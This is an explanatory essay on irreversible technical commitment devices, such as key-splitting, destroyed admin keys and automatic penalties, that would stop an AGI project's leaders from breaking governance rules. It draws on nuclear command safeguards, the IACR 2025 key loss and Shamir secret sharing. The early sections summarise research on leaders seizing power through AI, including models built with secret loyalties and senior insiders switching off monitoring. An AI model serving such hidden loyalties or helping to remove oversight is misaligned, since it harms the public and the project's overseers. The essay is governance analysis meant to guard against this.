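# Irreversible technical commitment devices for enforcing an AGI project's governance rules

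## Why an AGI project might remove its leaders' power to change the rules

An irreversible technical commitment device is an arrangement of hardware, software or cryptographic keys by which an organisation makes itself unable to take certain future actions. Engineers have built such devices for nuclear weapons, the master key of the internet's naming system, Apple's store of customers' backup keys and programs that run on blockchains. More recently, researchers have proposed them for AGI projects. An AGI project is any organisation, private, national or international, that builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. No such project has announced that it has bound itself irreversibly, so the evidence comes from the older systems, AI companies' current security practices and two detailed proposals. Each case bears on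 whether the device held against the people in charge and what happened when the rule it protected was wrong.

"Irreversible" is a relative term. A device is irreversible if the people it binds cannot undo it in the time that matters, even with the most effort and sacrifice they could bear. For example, a lock that takes two years to break is irreversible in a crisis that lasts a month.

The devices are meant to prevent one kind of broken promise. Suppose a project tells its investors, government and the public that it will get outsiders' consent before doing certain things: running its most capable model for a new purpose, altering the model, releasing it, devoting most of the project's computers to a single task, or changing whose interests the model serves. The outsiders rely on this promise when they supply money, chips or legal permission, or hold off from building a rival. Two years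 later the model is far more capable, and the leaders would gain a great deal by acting without consent. They also employ the staff, control the passwords and can call the meeting that amends the charter.

A charter gives weak protection here for technical reasons. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres on which models train and run) can use the model or retrain it to behave differently, whatever the charter permits. Encryption changes this somewhat by scrambling the file so that a copy is useless without the key, a long secret number. Who can use the model then depends partly on who holds the key, which an organisation can divide into shares or destroy.

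### Leadership capture

Leadership capture occurs when a project's leaders, or those who control them, use the project in violation of its founding rules. The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought. They examine the extreme case, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take over a state, and they think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this. Capture can also happen on a much smaller scale, such as when an executive uses an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board.

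Davidson and colleagues describe three ways leaders could use AI to seize power. They could openly make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. They could build in secret loyalties, so that a model appears to serve the law or the public while it advances one person's interests. Or they could gain access to capabilities that nobody else has. The third route depends least on anyone having bad intentions at the start, and it has two stages.

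The first stage concentrates capability in fewer projects. Training costs rise, some companies drop out, and a government may merge the rest on security grounds. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a small lead may also become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. The second stage happens inside the leading project. As models become more dangerous, the project sensibly restricts access to them, but the restrictions may not apply to the people at the top. A chief executive can ask for unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state can cite national security. Meanwhile, AI systems replace the researchers who needed access for their work and who might have noticed misuse and objected.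 A few people could then control capabilities that outsiders do not suspect exist. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

This is a forecast, and it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants only a moderate amount of power, or who sincerely believes that leaving it to others would end in catastrophe. A leader may therefore make the promise in good faith and break it later, so partners need more assurance than the leader's honesty today.

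Many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend are technical. Software could log and monitor every use of an unrestricted model, and access could require several people's permission. Different teams could control different stages of training. The project could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that anyone could later check for tampering. The researchers insist that security must hold against even the most senior insiders, but a senior insider can usually order a subordinate to switch a safeguard off. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's shorter version of the report, concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It says some others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, cannot be removed by one leader alone. Whether a technical safeguard can be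 made this hard to remove is an engineering question, but the general argument for wanting one is much older than AI.

### How giving up options can strengthen a position

The argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. The buyer can gain by making that option worse for himself, through an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and cannot get it cancelled, the seller's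 best choice is to accept $16,000.

Schelling describes the military version, burning a bridge, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An army stands with a bridge behind it. The enemy expects the defenders to retreat rather than fight if he keeps advancing, so he advances. If the defenders burn the bridge first, the enemy has to decide whether to advance against people who can only fight, and he may well stop. The defenders are no stronger than before and have lost an escape route, but the enemy now has to decide whether there will be a battle.

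In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His evidence consists of cases and reasoning, and he admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator has bound himself on purpose or by accident.

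The bet and the bridge both work against an opponent, but an AGI project mostly needs to reassure partners. Schelling distinguishes a threat, which commits someone to do a thing that would hurt both sides in the hope of never having to do it, from a promise, which commits someone to forgo a later gain so that the other side will dare to go first. His example of what makes promises possible is a corporation's right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because it could not give a lender any reason to trust it. An AGI project whose leaders can always change the rules has a similar problem, because its partners must deliver their chips, money or restraint now, and the project's side of the deal comes later, when it may no longer need them.

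Threats and promises also differ in who may cancel them. A threat fails if the opponent can release the person who made it from carrying it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. An AGI project can therefore bind its leaders without binding everyone forever. The leaders must be unable to undo the commitment, but the partners they made it to may keep the power to release them. Much of the danger in these devices comes from forgetting this and building one that nobody can undo.

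### Visible, understood and hard to undo

In Schelling's account, a commitment that the other side cannot see gives up flexibility needlessly. It would earn an AGI project no trust. A technical device would be hard for partners to check, because they would have to verify that the lock exists, that it covers the acts in question and that no second copy of the weights is stored elsewhere.

The terms must also be precise enough for outsiders to tell whether the project has kept them. Schelling gives the example of the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not first settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told whether a country had been rewarded or penalized, and the plan convinced few. Schelling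 advised attaching commitments to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. A rule against carrying weapons, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule against intending to use them. By the same reasoning, "five outside signatures before the weights leave this building" is a workable rule for an AGI project, unlike "no misuse of the weights". A rule against changing a model's intended loyalties is only partly checkable, since retraining is a visible act but its purpose may not be.

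If a rule is too precise to leave room for judgment, the people applying it can't use judgment when circumstances change. A rule about AI may refer to a kind of training or a size of computer that no longer matters a year later. Schelling's examples mostly avoid this problem because his bargains are short.

Schelling noticed that the commitment in his house example could be undone. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Most contracts have this weakness because they move the negotiation to someone else. Schelling proposed making the bet with many people, so that bringing all of them into the deal would cost too much. Dividing a key among many independent holders follows the same logic.

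### The doomsday machine

The most extreme version of this idea is a machine that carries out a threat without any human decision. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described one in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that, for perhaps $10 billion, a country could bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer fed by hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. An enemy could not hope that the president would hesitate, because the president would have no part in the decision. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, the machine would seem the ideal deterrent against direct attack.

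Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. The Hudson Institute, which he later co-founded, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine is superb on the first two but fails on the last. It makes deterrence as likely as possible to work, but if deterrence fails, it kills everyone and nobody can intervene. Kahn added that putting the machine back under human control would not make it acceptable, since no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world. He reported near-unanimous agreement that the idea was unacceptable. The Soviet Union nevertheless later built a partly automatic retaliation system.

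Schelling examined the same logic with more sympathy. He wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that it would not be crazy for a country to arrange things so that it *had* to carry out its threat, provided that the other side understood the consequences and had control over its own actions. Both conditions can fail. A secret machine deters nobody, because the other side doesn't know about it, but it still goes off, as in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. A country can also announce an automatic response without showing that a mechanism exists. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if the West sent tanks to Berlin, and the colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". Harriman was alarmed, but he had seen no mechanism.

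An error is worse than a failure of communication because it punishes people who did nothing. The sensors may misread an earthquake, or a subordinate may act without orders. Schelling's response was to make threats smaller. He imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that would have a small, publicly known chance each day of starting a war until the opponent complied. Because the risk begins at once, too large a chance would defeat the box's purpose, and a small one may be enough. He also recommended breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the opponent could learn from the first few penalties without anyone being ruined. For an AGI project, this favours a device that slows a data centre after an unauthorised run over one that erases the weights, at least wherever a false alarm is at all likely.

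### Binding oneself and binding others

The discussion so far treats the person who makes a commitment and the person it binds as the same. The political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote a well-known study of self-binding in 1979, came to doubt that this is usual in politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that political actors try to bind other people and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier belief that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Even Ulysses, the standard example of self-binding, constrained others as well as himself. He had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but he also put wax in the rowers' ears, apparently without asking for their views.

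The older view has some merit. Elster quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to disobey any royal command that breaks established law. Such a king binds himself through other people. Ulysses did too, since the rope would have been useless if his crew had obeyed his later orders to untie it. A project similarly asks outside keyholders to refuse a future order from the people who appointed them.

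A founder of an AGI project who locks in a rule a month before retiring gives up almost nothing compared with one who stays in charge, yet she binds her successor, the staff and possibly a public that never agreed to the rule. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, discusses the same difficulty for constitutions, asking why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive now. Constitutions can at least be amended, whereas an irreversible device may have no amendment procedure. Such a device could entrench the founders' advantage as easily as it restrains them, so founders intent on capture would have good reason to favor one that enforces rules they wrote themselves.

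### When the lock is worth its price

An invented example shows how the benefit and danger of a technical lock compare. Suppose a promise is worth 8 units to a project if its partners believe it, because they then contribute fully, and 2 units if they do not. The lock makes them believe it. With probability *p*, the locked rule turns out to be mistaken, and the project loses 40 units because it is stuck with the rule. Without the lock, the project can correct a mistake without losing anything.

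The project can expect 8 − 40*p* with the lock and 2 without it, so the lock is better only if *p* is below 6/40, or 15%.

The figures are arbitrary, but they show how the threshold moves. If an ordinary contract already half persuades the partners, so that the unlocked promise is worth 5, the lock adds only 3 and the threshold falls to 7.5%. If the partners can jointly amend the rule, so that the harm from a mistake is 10 instead of 40, the threshold rises to 60%. A rule with a 3% chance of going wrong each year has about a 14% chance of going wrong within five years and about a 17% chance within six, so a lock that expires after five years would pass the original test, but a permanent one would not.

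The sum also leaves out who bears the loss. The founders gain the 8 units early, when partners sign up, while the loss of 40 may fall on successors or the public years later, so founders who count only their own share of the gains and losses will lock in too much.

### Three kinds of device

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling lists three ways to commit oneself: irrevocably handing the final decision to someone else, removing the option to back out, and attaching a penalty to backing out. The technical devices fall into the same three groups.

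**Control divided among keyholders.** The project encrypts the weights and splits the key into shares, each held by a different person or body. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* of the *n* keyholders can unlock the weights together, but fewer cannot. The key is split mathematically so that in a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, two shares alone reveal nothing about it. Schelling mentions a simpler version, in which partners who distrust each other tear the treasure map in half. Leaders who want to escape a 3-of-5 scheme must win over, deceive or coerce three keyholders. But if three keyholders die, lose their shares or refuse to act, nobody can use the weights. Raising *k* makes it harder for leaders to take control but makes this kind of lockout more likely. The scheme also protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once the keyholders have unlocked them for a legitimate run, someone with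 access to the computer may be able to copy them.

An AGI project could build a system that enforces a rule, then destroy the passwords or keys that administrators would need to change it. Schelling noted similar everyday arrangements, including trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock, time locks on bank vaults, and a Yale rule that kept instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. All three also protect the person bound, since there is no point in threatening a driver who cannot open the door. An AGI project's staff might value the same protection against threats from a head of state. Destroying the keys leaves no keyholder to bribe, but it also means that nobody can repair a mistake.

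**An automatic penalty** leaves the forbidden act possible but triggers a punishment if someone commits it, such as handing over a deposit, shutting down chips or erasing the key to the model's weights. The penalty deters only if it exceeds what the offender stands to gain. A large deposit may be enough to stop a company from cutting a corner, but no sum of money will deter a leader who expects to gain control of a state. The only penalty that would deter such a leader is destroying the model, because the leader needs it to gain that control. The automatic penalties strong enough to stop leadership capture are therefore also the ones most like Kahn's machine, and a false alarm in one of them could destroy everything the project has built.

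## Nuclear weapons: two-person rules, coded locks and automatic retaliation

Governments with nuclear weapons faced an early version of the AGI project's problem. Thousands of guards, technicians and junior officers worked near the weapons, and no government wanted any of them to be able to fire one without orders. The United States banned anyone from working alone near a weapon and, from the 1960s, added coded locks. The Soviet Union also built a system to retaliate if its leaders were killed. These arrangements have been used for decades, although governments still keep much of the record secret.

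### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part in any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon. The aim is to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013).

Each unit that handles weapons marks out no-lone zones, where nobody may work alone. Both people working together must have passed the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear work, and must know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. Two people with only interim certification may not pair up, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if he doesn't. The Air Force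 allows exceptions in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but it does not count war exercises as emergencies.

Crews wire certain switches, covers and handles shut with numbered or specially stamped seals, so that anyone who opens one leaves a trace. Only a two-person team may install a seal, and the people who store the seals and stamping tools may not install them, which makes it hard for an installer to replace a broken seal unnoticed. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls.

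Launching a missile also takes two people. In American launch centres, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on the website The President and the Bomb.

These measures guard against a lone thief, a saboteur, a disturbed officer or an honest mistake. They do little against two people who conspire, and nothing against two people who obey an improper order from above. They also rely on people who may find them tiresome. Blair (2015), a former launch officer for the Minuteman, America's main land-based missile, writes that crews had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule and that the Air Force knowingly allowed it. He also cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear incidents between 2009 and 2013, ranging from equipment failures to deliberate breaches of safety rules.

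### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on the weapon itself, so someone who has the weapon cannot arm it without the code. Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Early models were simple electromechanical switches. The one on the Pershing missile's warhead took a single four-digit code, and some bombs had a version the crew operated from the cockpit. Little is public about the later designs.

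According to Bellovin, the original worry was about America's allies. By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and a congressional committee's report persuaded President Kennedy to pause this while officials studied the risks. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed the locks urgently. In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, present and future. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records that the decision covered the weapons of both American and allied forces, so the locks also constrained America's own soldiers from the start.

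Many commanders did not want the coded locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their operational purpose. The engineers first called the device a "prescribed" or "prohibited" action link, then changed the name to "permissive" partly in the hope of annoying the military less.

### The always/never conflict

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The Joint Chiefs had a serious objection to coded locks, arguing that one device could not make the weapons both safer and readier for use. A lock adds a part that can break and requires a code, which might have to arrive during an attack designed to block communications.

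Suppose, to take invented figures, that 1,000 missiles survive a surprise attack and that each has a 10% chance of never receiving its unlock code. The lock then disables about 100 missiles when the country needs them to retaliate. In return, it may prevent an unauthorised launch, perhaps in an ordinary year when nobody would have noticed the danger. A commander can measure in exercises how often codes fail to arrive, but he can hardly measure how many unauthorised launches the lock prevents, and his superiors judge him mainly on readiness.

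Blair (2014), writing about Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes secret American studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents therefore gave senior commanders conditional authority to launch on their own. This made it more likely that the United States could retaliate after such an attack, but it also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

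The "never" requirement also covers accidents, which a lock against people may not prevent. In its 1962 manual for Minuteman crews, the Air Force warned that a particular alarm meant about half the conditions for launch were already met, and that one more error or malfunction could begin a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would hold this off for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only remedy was to park a truck in neutral on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

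### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks is that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Minuteman missile force, set the launch codes to 00000000. Blair (2004) made the claim public in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, after asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the missiles' locks at the time. In a popular, embellished version, which Thompson (2009) repeats in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, McNamara ordered locks on every nuclear weapon in 1962, an irritated SAC set all the codes to zeros, and the Defense Department found out only in 1977.

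Kennedy's 1962 decision was narrower than this, because it concerned weapons in NATO commands. The Minuteman lock was a panel in the underground launch centre, not a PAL inside a warhead. The crew used it to send a signal that prepared the missiles to accept a launch command.

The Air Force has denied the story, stating in a document for Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replied in 2015 by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition has a picture of a panel with eight thumbwheels, all at zero, and describes this as their normal setting. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. An unlock code first appears in the March 1978 edition, which adds a step for a crew member to dial it in.

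SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, explains the change and is stronger evidence than anyone's memory. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep while the other kept watch. To make that safe, it had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the room and sending it with the launch order instead.

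Until 1977, then, a Minuteman crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. The two sides may disagree partly over whether a row of zeros that nobody had to dial counts as a code. The manuals also don't show whether SAC chose the zeros to get around civilian orders or never used the panel. For anyone designing a commitment device, where the code is kept matters more than its digits. A lock does not restrain people who keep the code beside it, and in this case the organisation it was supposed to restrain was also in charge of setting it.

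### Who can refuse

Even a working lock does not stop the president from ordering a nuclear strike. No Cabinet member can curb that authority, as Jacobson (2018) noted in *Q&A*, introducing an interview with Blair. The officers who receive the order check that it comes from the president, and the crews check that the message is genuine, but neither check covers whether the order is wise. An officer might refuse an order he thought illegal, but he would be disobeying it, because the procedure gives him no veto. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause, and to protect presidents from pressure to retaliate in haste.

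The locks do not give the president exclusive control either. Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the military in both the United States and Russia holds all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. Headquarters can send a crew the code it needs without first getting one from the president. The president's control over the generals therefore rests on law and habit, much as a board's control over a chief executive does.

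The Soviet Union seems to have divided the decision to launch among several leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the communication links needed to transmit the order. An alarm would set off a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from terminals in their "nuclear suitcases". Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, though he cautions that there is no reliable information about who had to be on the call.

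According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the Russian system also would not pass on a launch order until the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would begin without this signal, so staff at the central command post would have to create one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This prevented the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. The details may be wrong, because the chapter relies on a few unclassified reports and, according to its notes, almost no information exists about the Russian system.

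This arrangement comes closer to what an AGI project would need, but a coup in August 1991 exposed its weakness. Hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, to his holiday home in Crimea. The Moscow Times reported that three people had briefcases with codes for authorising a nuclear strike, one of them the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. The others were Gorbachev and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had joined the plot. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported warnings that the plotters were believed to have had all the launch codes.

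Moiseyev later told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes during the coup, which made all three briefcases useless. If he was telling the truth, one general could cancel the authority of the other two keyholders, although in this case the outcome was fortunate. The Moscow Times added that the briefcase codes were apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the military also controlled separate codes that enabled the missiles to fire. Dividing the codes among three people gave less protection than it could have, because one was a prisoner, one was a plotter and the third was the plotter's subordinate.

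### Perimeter

The fear of losing the leadership in a surprise attack also led Soviet engineers towards something like Kahn's doomsday machine. They called it Perimeter, and it was also known as the Dead Hand. Blair's 1993 article brought it to public notice. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details of their accounts.

Blair described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which then sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket carried a transmitter instead of a warhead. In flight, it relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched automatically towards a target area in Kamchatka. In a war, such command rockets would broadcast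 to missile fields across the Soviet Union, and the missiles would launch without any action by their local crews.

Thompson's account, which relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, gives the order of events:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is almost dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
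3. If the sensors find signs of an explosion, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, the command rockets take off.

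The main dispute is how automatic the fourth and fifth steps were. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic, which left no obvious place for a human decision. Some American intelligence officials doubted his report from the start, according to the Roanoke Times (1993). Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, said his instinct was that the Soviets would not build such a system, but he would not rule it out.

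Soviet insiders have contradicted one another about whether the military deployed an automatic trigger. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told the American researcher John Hines in 1993 that he and his staff had designed one that would launch the command rockets by itself if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then apparently chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the Pentagon-funded study that contains the interview, notes that Korobushin had himself revealed the system's existence to Hines months earlier. General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously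 Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees said the military had deployed the automatic trigger and would activate it only in a crisis.

The evidence now favours the view that a launch required a human decision. Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker *can* launch but don't have to, and said that the high command had rejected every fully automatic design. Podvig, who cites Soviet documents as well as interviews, concludes that the system never operated in the automatic mode. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan was for the rockets to launch unless an order to stop arrived in time, and the Soviets gave this up partly because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. Some of the testimony may conflict because people use "Dead Hand" for both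 the rejected trigger and the system the Soviets built.

Human control was still limited. Perimeter bypassed the missile crews, each of whom might have hesitated, and could leave the decision to one officer in a bunker, with instruments indicating that his country had been destroyed. Podvig says outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve command post had. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, Yarynich answered that he could not say.

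By Schelling's reasoning, it is strange that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, since a hidden threat deters nobody. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter, and neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was built. Podvig describes a 1980s proposal to switch on the automatic mode in a period of threat and notify the adversary, but it did not win enough support among the Soviet leadership.

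The Soviets kept the system secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another reason, which was that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate later, he can wait to see whether bombs fall. This explanation comes from people defending the system decades afterwards, but it fits Podvig's account of Soviet procedures, which allowed leaders to delay until they had confirmation of an attack. It also shows that a secret device can influence behaviour if the people it is meant to influence know about it. Here those people were inside the government, whereas an AGI project's partners are mostly outside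 the project.

Perimeter's wait for explosions also protected against one kind of false alarm. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were on their way from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. A machine that retaliated on satellite data alone would have had no such check. Perimeter required both a loss of contact with the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions, which ground sensors can confirm more reliably than a distant launch. A large accident during a communications failure might still have met both conditions.

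### Dividing authority at the top of an AGI project

An AGI project could copy most of the American system. Requiring two trained people for every task that touches the model weights would hinder a spy or a disgruntled engineer, and encrypting the weights would make a stolen copy hard to use without the key, roughly as a PAL does for a stolen bomb. Neither measure would do much to restrain a chief executive who can order both employees to proceed and tell the security team to release the key. Similarly, the American locks do not restrain the president and were never meant to. They were also reversible, since the government that installed them could always have removed them.

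To bind its leaders, a project would have to give part of the authority to people they cannot command. The Soviet rule for a first strike nominally did this by also requiring the defence minister's order, but the minister served under the leader he was supposed to check, and in 1991 he conspired against that leader. Outside keyholders would need different employers, and preferably different governments, so that no one person could dismiss or arrest enough of them to defeat the check. They would also have to keep their shares of the key away from the project's buildings, as SAC eventually did with the Minuteman codes. No administrator should be able to replace the keys alone, as Moiseyev said he had done.

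An AGI project can tolerate more delay than a nuclear force can. A missile commander may have minutes to act before his missiles are destroyed, whereas a company that waits three days for permission to run a new model usually loses only time and money. The project can therefore give much more priority to preventing unauthorized use, and require several outside approvals where a general would accept none. The exception is an emergency in which the project needs its model immediately, for instance to defend against a cyberattack by a rival's AI. Leaders will probably ask for a bypass for such emergencies, similar to the launch authority that presidents gave their commanders. If the chief executive could use the bypass alone, the outside keyholders could no longer check the chief executive's power, so the bypass also needs a second, independent keyholder.

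## The cryptographers' election of 2025: how shared keys work and how they are lost

An outside keyholder can stop a project's leaders from acting alone, but can also lose a key the project needs. This happened in 2025 to researchers who study divided keys. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, elects its board through Helios, an online system that keeps ballots encrypted and decrypts only the totals. The 2025 vote, for four officers and three directors, ran from 17 October to 16 November (IACR, 2025). A week before it opened, the chair of the election committee told the board that preparations were going as planned.

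The committee's three members were trustees, each with a private key, and Helios needed all three keys to produce a result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. In its notice of 21 November, IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and told members that nobody could obtain the tally. The ballots were intact, and the other two trustees had already completed their share of the decryption.

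The committee voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president at the time, replaced him. The committee promised a 2-of-3 threshold and a written procedure for trustees. The rerun closed on 20 December and evidently succeeded, since IACR lists Allison Bishop as president and has filled the other six seats for terms from 2026 to 2028.

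The encryption worked even against the people in charge, since neither the board nor two of the three trustees could read the votes. The mistake was requiring all three trustees to take part. IACR recovered in about a month because it could ask its members to vote again. An AGI project that lost the key to its only copy of the weights would have to train the model again, if it still could.

### Shamir's secret sharing

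Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to build *k*-of-*n* schemes in 1979. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Here is a 2-of-3 example with very small numbers:

1. The person splitting the secret, called the dealer, picks a prime number larger than the secret, here 11. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2.
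2. The secret is 4. The dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, *f*(*x*) = 4 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0.
3. Keyholder 1 receives *f*(1) = 7, keyholder 2 receives *f*(2) = 10, and keyholder 3 receives *f*(3) = 13, which becomes 2. The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope.
4. Any two keyholders can find the line again. Keyholders 1 and 2 see that it rises by 3 in one step, so at *x* = 0 its height is 7 − 3 = 4.

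The last step amounts to doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. Keyholders 2 and 3 use the multipliers 3 and −2 instead and get 3 × 10 − 2 × 2 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 4. In general, keyholder *i*'s multiplier is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other keyholders *j* taking part. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. A threshold of *k* needs a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients.

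Suppose keyholder 1 tries to work out the secret alone from the share 7. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 7; if it were 1, the slope would be 6, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before. More computing power would not help. The same holds for any group of fewer than *k* keyholders.

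A real key is far larger, often a number of about 77 digits, but the procedure is the same. It is weak at two points, because the dealer knows the whole secret at the start and whoever combines the shares knows it at the end. Cryptographers have ways to avoid both weaknesses.

### Using a key without assembling it

In threshold decryption, each keyholder applies their share to the encrypted message and hands over only the result. Helios uses ElGamal encryption, in which the secret key is an exponent. The shares above can illustrate this if the messages use remainders after division by 23, because the powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, matching the prime used to calculate the shares.

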